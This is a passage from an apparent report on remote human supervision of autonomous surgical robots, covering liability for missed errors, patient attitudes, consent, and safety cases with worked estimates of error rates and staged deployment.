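The white paper advises each hospital to set up a committee that includes clinicians, AI experts and patients, and to appoint a senior officer responsible for its clinical AI. Someone should also monitor how staff use the tools day to day, as hospital pharmacists do with drugs. Hospitals should audit the AI's performance, plan for incidents, and consider requiring surgeons to hold a certificate for each tool showing that they know how the tool fails. Developers should build in limits that stop people from using a tool on the wrong kind of patient. Small hospitals may need help from specialist societies to do all this.

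This is good advice for reducing errors, but Hashimoto and colleagues admit that such oversight may not settle who is liable when a patient is harmed. The audits they recommend measure the AI but not its supervisors, and a certificate in how a robot fails does not prove that a supervisor can spot a failure as it happens.

### Should the supervisor answer for a missed error?

Many surgeons think that a surgeon must remain answerable for whatever happens in the operating room. When a patient starts to bleed, someone beside them has to be able to stop the robot, change the plan and give orders without first consulting a manufacturer. A person with that much power should have to justify how they used it, and the patient should know who that person is. The surgeon also could have refused to use the robot. In *AI in the OR*, Congdon (2026) says that the surgeon in the room should probably have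 the final say, but notes that liability remains unresolved.

Surgeons seem to accept that they remain responsible when they use AI. This was the view of participants in focus groups with 18 surgeons from Europe and the United States, described in the cardiothoracic review. A survey in the same review found that 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of doctors would hold the clinician responsible for an error made with an AI's help. Doctors were more likely than the public to blame the vendor as well (43.8% against 32.9%). The party that respondents would blame may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

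The opposing argument is that making people pay for harm prevents it only if they could have avoided it by being careful. The manufacturer chooses the camera, the display, the training data and how long the robot waits. If it can answer every claim by producing the supervisor's approval, it has less reason to improve any of them, and the next patient faces the same danger. The cardiothoracic review warns against using the surgeon as a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for failures beyond their control. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, expect surgeons to operate less and oversee more as robots gain autonomy, and want clear responsibilities so that no single party carries a disproportionate burden.

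Defenders of the surgeon's responsibility can reply that almost any missed error looks undetectable to the person who missed it, and that supervisors who expected to be excused might look less carefully. An injured patient could also face a surgeon, a hospital and a manufacturer who all blame one another. Tests with planted errors would reduce the need to rely on the supervisor's own view of whether an error was detectable, because they show how often competent supervisors catch a given mistake under the same conditions. If nearly all of them catch it, a surgeon who missed it would need to explain why, but if hardly any do, the manufacturer should not have relied on supervisors to catch it.

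However, poor average performance would not excuse every supervisor. A supervisor who knows that the picture is inadequate can refuse to approve, and the average may be poor because the whole profession has become careless.

Someone at the bedside does need authority over the robot, but that does not justify making the supervisor liable for every error. A surgeon can have complete power to stop a robot without being liable for faults that nobody could have seen. When the supervisor is in another city, the argument from bedside authority applies to the bedside surgeon rather than the supervisor. A fairer rule would make each party answerable for what it could control. The cardiothoracic review proposes something similar. Surgeons would keep duties they cannot delegate, such as judging whether the output fits the patient and rescuing the patient when it fails, while manufacturers and hospitals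 would answer for design, testing and monitoring.

### A clip on the wrong duct after two seconds

Suppose the clipping robot again mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, and a supervisor in another city approves the clip after watching two seconds of video. The robot then cuts the duct, and the patient needs major surgery to repair it.

Those who hold the surgeon answerable would say that approving without enough information is careless in itself, so it hardly matters whether the video showed the mistake. Two seconds is too short to follow a duct and see where it leads. Surgeons learn to clear away tissue until they can see that only two tubes enter the gallbladder, and a supervisor who has not seen this should refuse approval.

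People who worry about liability sinks would ask who decided on two seconds, and the answer affects the case more than anything in the picture.

| What the investigation finds | Who seems most responsible |
|---|---|
| The robot would have waited, and another view would have shown the error | The supervisor |
| The robot would have waited, but most competent surgeons would have been misled by every available view | The manufacturer, if it knew or should have known this |
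| The robot would have closed the clip unless the supervisor objected within two seconds | The manufacturer, and the hospital that accepted the design |
| The hospital had given the supervisor four patients, and another robot was asking for help | The hospital |

These are judgements about fairness, and courts in different countries might decide otherwise. In every version, the robot misidentified the duct, so the patient could argue that the robot was defective whatever the supervisor did. In the first version, the supervisor's carelessness would not necessarily free the manufacturer from liability.

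A hospital should also settle the bedside surgeon's responsibilities in advance, by writing down whether that surgeon or the supervisor checks the anatomy. The bedside surgeon could have stopped the robot, but may have been watching the patient's condition and relying on the supervisor to identify the duct. The hospital could also ask the bedside surgeon to make a fresh check before the cut, when the team can still remove a misplaced clip.

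If the software saves only the word "approved" and a time, the supervisor will look responsible in all four versions. It should also save what the supervisor saw and for how long, what would have happened if the supervisor had not answered, and which other requests were waiting.

### What 50 patients thought

Patients care about who controls the robot. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviews, held by video call between April and July 2025, usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Each began with a short introduction to current robots and to future ones that might carry out some steps by themselves. None of the participants was being offered such an operation.

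More than half of respondents (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but their willingness depended on what the robot would control. Only 14% were quite or extremely willing to let it make decisions that could leave them disabled. The figure for letting it control the instruments is 43% in the paper's results and 46% in its summary. Nearly all respondents wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the operation.

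Participants hoped for more precise surgery, quicker recovery and fewer human errors. Some liked the idea of a robot sparing a tired surgeon at the end of a long day, and one woman who had travelled four hours for treatment thought robots could bring good surgery to small hospitals like her local one. Participants also worried about power cuts, hacking and software faults, and about surgeons relying on the robot so much that they could no longer finish an operation. One feared a glitch that would leave it "too late for the surgeon to correct", a concern similar to the problem of the two-second approval.

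Asked to choose from 18 topics, participants wanted to know the following before deciding:

| Topic | Share who wanted to be told |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used in the operation | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that these robots work | 78% |
| Whether their data will help train the robot | 76% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
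| Alternative treatments | 74% |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| Payments from the surgeon or hospital to the manufacturer | 22% |

The sample is too small and self-selected to show what patients in general would accept. The researchers contacted 572 people to find 50 participants, and even if the sample had been random, the true figure behind the 56% could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. The introduction also described several benefits of the robots, and participants then repeated some of these as their own hopes. The study is more useful as a guide to what patients want to discuss. Its clearest finding for remote supervision is that all the participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot did the work.

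### Consent when the supervisor is elsewhere

A patient who signs an ordinary consent form for robotic surgery will probably assume that the surgeon they met will be in the room. If the supervisor will be in another city, someone has to tell the patient plainly, well before the day of the operation. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain what the AI does, who does the rest, how they can override it, and how much training they have had with it. According to the cardiothoracic review, the duty to explain should grow with the AI's influence on care, so software that sharpens an image needs less discussion than a robot that chooses where to place a clip.

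For remote supervision, the conversation should cover:

- which steps the robot will carry out by itself;
- where the supervisor will be, how often they have supervised this robot, and how many other patients they will be watching;
- who will be at the bedside, and whether that person can finish the operation or only control bleeding;
- what will happen if the robot or the link fails, including how long a takeover has taken in rehearsals;
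- how often the robot and its supervisors have made serious errors, or an admission that nobody knows yet;
- who will keep the recordings, and whether the manufacturer can use them for training;
- what the alternatives are, including surgery by hand, a longer wait or a journey to another hospital.

Some patients will want all of this information and others very little. The cardiothoracic review describes a survey of 1,000 people in which preferences about being told of AI in diagnosis varied with age, sex and income. A surgeon could give everyone the main points and offer the rest. Congdon describes a spine surgeon who shows patients examples of robotic surgery. A short video of the robot pausing for approval might explain supervision better than a form.

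Patients also need a real choice. Those in a remote town may accept an autonomous robot because the only alternative is a journey they cannot afford, so a hospital that offers remote supervision should tell them about any help with travel.

Consent also has legal limits. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that no one is automatically liable for an unavoidable complication if the patient knew about the risk, but failing to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk can still be negligent. A hospital that gives a remote supervisor only two seconds to look may therefore be negligent even if the patient accepted that the supervisor might miss something.

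## Building a safety case for supervised robot surgery

A safety case organises the evidence needed to tell a patient how often the robot and its supervisor make serious errors. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). No one appears to have published one for a learned policy that operates on soft tissue, so the example below relies on evidence from pig tissue, telesurgery and experiments with AI that only advises.

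### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with one top claim about a defined use. The team building it divides this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing until a test, analysis or record can directly support each one. A reviewer can then trace the links between claims and evidence in either direction.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), sets out a safety case pattern for machines that make decisions without direct human control. The top claim is that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Two claims support it: the machine is safe in the conditions its designers defined, and it remains safe enough if it leaves them. The clipping robot could leave those conditions if an artery crosses the duct, the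 patient bleeds heavily or the link is lost.

The robot therefore has to detect when conditions have changed, and its designers have to decide beforehand how it will respond. Hawkins and colleagues call this planned response a minimum risk strategy. The robot could hand control to a human, but they warn that nobody may be available or the handover may fail, and that continuing autonomously can then be safest. For example, if the link drops while the robot is closing a clip on a bleeding artery, it should probably finish.

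A good safety case also includes reasons to doubt its claims. The York pattern marks the claims that need a separate argument for confidence, such as the claim that the designers have found all the hazards. In surgery, a claim that the robot rarely errs should appear beside the fact that every test gallbladder came from a healthy pig.

The pattern leaves open what "sufficiently safe" means. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. An average can also hide harm to a minority, since a robot that outperformed surgeons overall might still do worse on inflamed gallbladders. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes a proposal by Koopman and Widen to define safety as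 meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is reducing total risk. For surgery, one constraint could be that no identifiable group of patients does worse with the robot than with a surgeon.

### What the standards cover

The general standard for medical devices is ISO 14971, published by the International Organization for Standardization as *Medical devices* (2019). It describes a process in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work, throughout the life of the device. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify what level is acceptable. A manufacturer could follow the process and still choose a limit that many surgeons would reject, so a safety case has to defend the limit as well as show that the robot meets it.

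Guidance on applying the standard to machine learning followed in June 2026. It covers problems such as biased training data, autonomy and a model's performance drifting over time, according to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*. However, ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. This could leave out the failure detector that Huang and colleagues built around an image-generating model, although surgical robots need this kind of safeguard.

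The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC's) *Medical electrical equipment* (2019), known as IEC 80601-2-77, is the international safety standard for surgical robots. The IEC chose the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" because its working group agreed that the equipment only assists a surgeon, who keeps some level of control or supervision. The standard adds two performance requirements: there must be no unacceptable risk if information essential to the surgery degrades, or if control of the instruments degrades. It also defines a protective stop, which halts movement but lets the operation resume afterwards. A person or the software can trigger it.

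Chinzei (2019), who led the standard's working group, explains it from a draft in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*. Because the main surgeon is looking at the endoscope picture, the standard allows other staff to watch the arms outside the body and react to danger there. It has no requirements specific to autonomy or image guidance. Chinzei writes that engineers need more experience before a mandatory standard sets requirements for autonomy. IEC (2026) has put a revised edition out for voting, and its scope still does not mention autonomy. Complying with the current standard is therefore good evidence about motors, stops and electrical safety, but very little evidence about whether a policy can tell two ducts apart.

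Chinzei also describes an earlier IEC technical report, which concluded that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. But it can create new ways for harm to occur, such as the operator losing track of the situation. A safety case should therefore start from what can go wrong in a particular step, not from the robot's autonomy level.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, such as the robot's learned policy. The broader York guidance covers the whole machine, but only the work done before it enters service, so a hospital would need its own evidence on maintenance, staffing and updates.

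### A case for clipping and cutting

A top claim for the clipping robot might be that serious injury is no more common when this version of the software clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery than when surgeons do the same step by hand. The claim would apply to planned gallbladder removals in adults whose anatomy a surgeon has confirmed, with a supervisor at another hospital and a surgeon at the bedside.

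Most of that sentence limits the claim. It excludes emergency operations, children, later versions of the software, and supervisors with two patients. The claim needs six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely errs | Thousands of cases with varied anatomy, judged by independent reviewers | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body (autonomous robot) |
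| Its errors are visible | Experts study the robot's real errors on the supervisor's display, with unlimited time | None for this step |
| The supervisor notices them | Rare errors, planted and real, in live video during full-length shifts | Still pictures with mock cutting lines (advice only) |
| There is time to stop | Time from error to standstill over the real link, including the slowest supervisors | Delay experiments (mostly teleoperation) and driving simulators |
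| Stopping leaves the patient safe | Forced stops at every point of the movement, with bleeding | One rabbit operation stopped before the policy moved (autonomous robot) |
| The bedside team can finish | Unannounced, timed drills and records of real takeovers | One unplanned takeover in São Paulo (teleoperation) |

Whether errors are visible on the display and whether the supervisor notices them need separate tests, because the two problems have different remedies. If a fifth of the robot's errors cannot be seen on the display, training cannot bring the supervisor's miss rate below 20%. Catching those errors requires a better view or another instrument.

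The supervisor also needs enough time to stop the robot after noticing an error. A very reliable robot could make up for an inattentive supervisor, but it would still need a safe way to stop and a capable bedside team, because links and cables fail even when the robot's policy is right.

### Putting numbers on the risk

The sub-claims feed into an estimate of harm for each clip or cut:

harm = (robot error rate × chance the human misses it × chance a missed error injures) + harm caused by needless intervention

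The chance of a miss has to include errors that the supervisor notices too late. The formula also has to include needless interventions, because interrupting a robot that is operating correctly can injure the patient too.

Suppose the robot errs in 2% of clips and cuts, and the supervisor misses 60.6% of those errors, the rate at which surgeons accepted wrong cutting lines in the experiment by Morais and colleagues. An error would then go uncaught in about 1.2% of steps, and this risk accumulates over the six clips and two cuts that each gallbladder needs. In the table, one uncaught error in 10 is assumed to injure the patient. That proportion and the 2% error rate are invented. The rate of needless interruption, 23.1% of correct actions, comes from the same experiment as the 60.6%.

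| In 1,000 operations | Number |
|---|---|
| Clips and cuts | 8,000 |
| Robot errors | 160 |
| Errors the supervisor stops | 63 |
| Errors the supervisor lets through | 97 |
| Injuries from those errors | about 10 |
| Injuries if nobody supervised | 16 |
| Correct clips and cuts interrupted | about 1,810 |

Supervision prevents about six injuries in this example, but halving the robot's error rate would prevent eight. The benefit of supervision would disappear if about one in 290 needless interruptions injured somebody. That rate is unlikely if interrupting means pausing for another look, but quite possible if it means taking over the instruments each time.

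Published rates of bile duct injury in ordinary keyhole gallbladder removal mostly fall between about 1 and 5 per 1,000 operations, depending on which injuries and patients a study counts. A rate of 10 per 1,000 would be clearly worse. To match a rate of 3 per 1,000 with the same supervisor, the robot could err in at most about 0.6% of clips and cuts. The comparison is rough because surgeons can also injure a bile duct while dissecting, before they place any clip.

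The 60.6% figure can only illustrate the method, because the surgeons judged still pictures in which errors were common. The miss rate in a real operation could be much lower or higher. If the robot made errors in 2% of steps, a supervisor who missed 10% of them would leave 0.2% of steps with an uncaught error, and one who missed 90% would leave 1.8%. If a safety case depends on the miss rate, its developers have to measure that rate with the actual robot, display and staff.

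### What a run of successes proves

SRT-H, the autonomous gallbladder robot, succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in its test. A robot that fails 31% of the time would still complete eight operations without a failure about 5% of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05), so 31% is the 95% upper bound on SRT-H's failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but eight successes are too few to show that.

With no failures in *n* independent cases, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is large.

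| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 operations therefore takes about 3,000 operations without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. Counting clips and cuts instead of operations makes SRT-H's record look longer, with 64 successes in a row. But a robot that erred in 2% of clips and cuts would still have about a 27% chance of completing all 64 without an error, so the test does not rule out the error rate in the worked example. The eight clips and cuts on one gallbladder also share the same anatomy and camera position, so they are not really independent.

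A test can also reject a good robot. Suppose a regulator demanded 1,000 operations without a bile duct injury, to show a rate below 3 in 1,000. A robot as safe as a surgeon whose rate is 3 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing, and one 10 times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Regulators can avoid this with larger trials that allow a few injuries, but someone has to decide how many injuries are acceptable while the evidence accumulates.

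Multiplying the robot's error rate by the supervisor's miss rate gives the rate of uncaught errors only if the robot's real errors are no harder to see than those planted to test the supervisor, and there are good reasons to expect them to be harder. Three hundred operations without an error would put the robot's error rate below 1%, and a supervisor who caught all 60 planted errors would have a miss rate below 5%. If the multiplication were valid, these results would show fewer than one uncaught error in 2,000 operations, from 360 tests instead of about 6,000.

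### When every safeguard uses the same camera

The policy, the failure detector and the supervisor may all depend on one endoscope, as does an AR overlay if the software aligns it using the endoscope picture. When smoke or blood hides the duct, the policy is more likely to choose the wrong tube, the detector has less information, the overlay may drift, and the supervisor cannot see well enough to object.

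In an invented example, the view is poor in 5% of steps, and the robot errs in 2% of steps overall.

| | Clear view | Poor view | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 95% | 5% | |
| Robot errs | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Detector misses an error | 5% | 60% | 7.75% |
| Supervisor misses an error | 20% | 80% | 23% |

Multiplying the three averages gives about 36 uncaught errors in 100,000 steps. Calculating the errors separately for clear and poor views gives about 514, 14 times as many, and nearly all of them happen when the view is poor. Each safeguard would show good results in its own test report, but the estimate for the whole system would be far too low.

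Even with a clean lens, people and software can misread the same picture. A 2003 study by Way and colleagues, cited by Hashimoto and colleagues, traced bile duct injuries in keyhole surgery to the mental shortcuts surgeons use to interpret what they see. For example, a main bile duct pulled out of its usual line can look like a cystic duct. A policy trained on surgeons' demonstrations may learn the same shortcut, and its supervisor will find the resulting error convincing.

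Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to look for such common causes of failure throughout development. They give the example of an office robot that sometimes fails to detect translucent walls and needs a different type of sensor added. A second endoscope beside the first would help with a dirty lens but much less with misleading anatomy. To test for common causes, a hospital could smear the lens, add smoke or use recordings of difficult anatomy, then count how often the policy, detector and supervisor all fail on the same case.

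### Does supervision justify early use?

No new surgical technique has a record in thousands of patients before its first use. Supporters of early supervised use can argue that a surgeon who catches even 39% of the robot's errors makes the first patients safer than the robot alone would. They can also argue that hospitals can learn how often the robot errs only by using it. Surgeons also injure bile ducts, so demanding perfection from the robot could keep a better method from patients. When bone-milling robots entered practice, surgeons approved a plan and then watched the robot work.

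But having a supervisor can also lead people to accept a worse robot. Suppose a manufacturer assumes that supervisors catch 90% of errors and aims for 3 injuries per 1,000 operations. If one uncaught error in 10 injures someone, as assumed earlier, the manufacturer could release a robot that errs in 3.75% of clips and cuts. If supervisors actually caught 39.4% of errors, there would be about 18 injuries per 1,000 operations. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that designers of surgical AI currently assume the surgeon will provide critical oversight, even though cognitive biases can undermine that oversight.

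*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which discusses advanced AI systems in general, reports sceptics' concern that safety cases can give false assurance. It warns that setting out to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning, but also notes that writing the argument down forces people to state their assumptions. A robot's manufacturer has a reason to want the argument to succeed, so somebody else should be paid to look for flaws in it.

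The case for early use is convincing if the robot would be nearly as safe as a surgeon without supervision, but weak if the robot needs an alert human to make it acceptable, because nobody has shown that humans stay that alert. With a supervisor who has the miss rate in the example, the robot's error rate can be only about 1.65 times what would be acceptable without one. Until a hospital has measured a lower miss rate, it should not claim a larger benefit from supervision in its safety case.

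### Designs that need less vigilance

**Hard motion limits** in software can block any movement that is too fast, too forceful or outside an allowed region, whatever the policy commands. *Human-Supervised AI-Driven Smart Actuator System for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotics* (Saxena and Saxena, 2025) proposes a filter that blocks any action that violates mathematical safety constraints. The filter is untested, but the rabbit experiments used simpler limits on a live animal. Cho and colleagues note that keeping a tool away from critical anatomy requires accurate registration between robot and patient, which is hard to maintain when tissue moves. Limits on speed, force and the instrument's entry point don't depend on a scan. They can prevent a lunge or a tear, but they can't stop the robot from clipping the wrong duct with a gentle, accurate movement.

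**Pauses before irreversible acts.** The robot should stop before each clip and cut, and continue only if the surgeon explicitly approves. Saxena and Saxena suggest instead that the surgeon hold down a pedal while the robot works, so that lifting a foot stops it. This lets the surgeon stop the robot quickly, but a distracted surgeon could keep holding the pedal down. A system could combine the two methods, requiring the pedal for movement and separate approval for each clip or cut. The cuts need the most careful checks, because the team can still remove a misplaced clip but can't undo a cut. Each operation has only two cuts, so checking them can take more time and resources.

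That check should use something other than the ordinary endoscope picture. Surgeons can already inject dye into the bile ducts and take an X-ray, which shows how the ducts connect even when the surface view is misleading. But injecting the dye may require a small cut in the duct that the team has yet to identify. A fluorescent dye that makes the ducts glow under near-infrared light is quicker, but the light usually returns through the same endoscope, so blood on the lens can spoil that image too. Whoever reads the result should do so before seeing which tube the robot has labelled.

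**Staged release.** Hawkins and colleagues describe a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which a machine may work when the full set would be unsafe. They use it mainly for faults. For example, a shuttle bus that has lost its long-range sensors continues at low speed. A hospital could apply this to a new robot by starting with narrow conditions and widening them as evidence accumulates.

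| Stage | What the robot does | Where the supervisor is | What to show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records where it would clip, without moving | A surgeon operates by hand and does not see the proposals | Very few wrong proposals in thousands of varied patients |
| 2 | Clips and cuts on models and live animals | At a console in the room | Safe stops and takeovers, including during bleeding |
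| 3 | Clips and cuts in selected patients with clear anatomy | At a console in the room | Few errors, a measured miss rate and no serious injury in several hundred patients |
| 4 | The same | Elsewhere in the hospital | Miss rate and takeover times no worse than before |
| 5 | The same | At another hospital, with a surgeon at the bedside | Continued monitoring |

The silent first stage is the easiest way to collect 3,000 cases, because no patient depends on the robot. Independent reviewers would compare each proposal with the anatomy, including for patients the robot would not yet be allowed to treat. This would test whether the policy can identify the correct tube, but not whether it can place a clip without tearing anything, since the robot never touches the tissue.

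Three hundred injury-free patients at the third stage would still leave an upper bound of 1% on the injury rate, which is above the usual rate for surgeons. The decision to go on would therefore rest partly on evidence from the earlier stages, and this should be stated in the safety case. Hospitals that pool their records could lower the bound much faster than one hospital could, provided they use the same software, cameras and definition of an error.

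The robot should also be able to move back through the stages. After a serious injury, an unexplained rise in errors or the introduction of a new camera, it should return to narrower conditions until someone has worked out what changed. A retrained policy should go back to silent proposals, because the old results came from different software.
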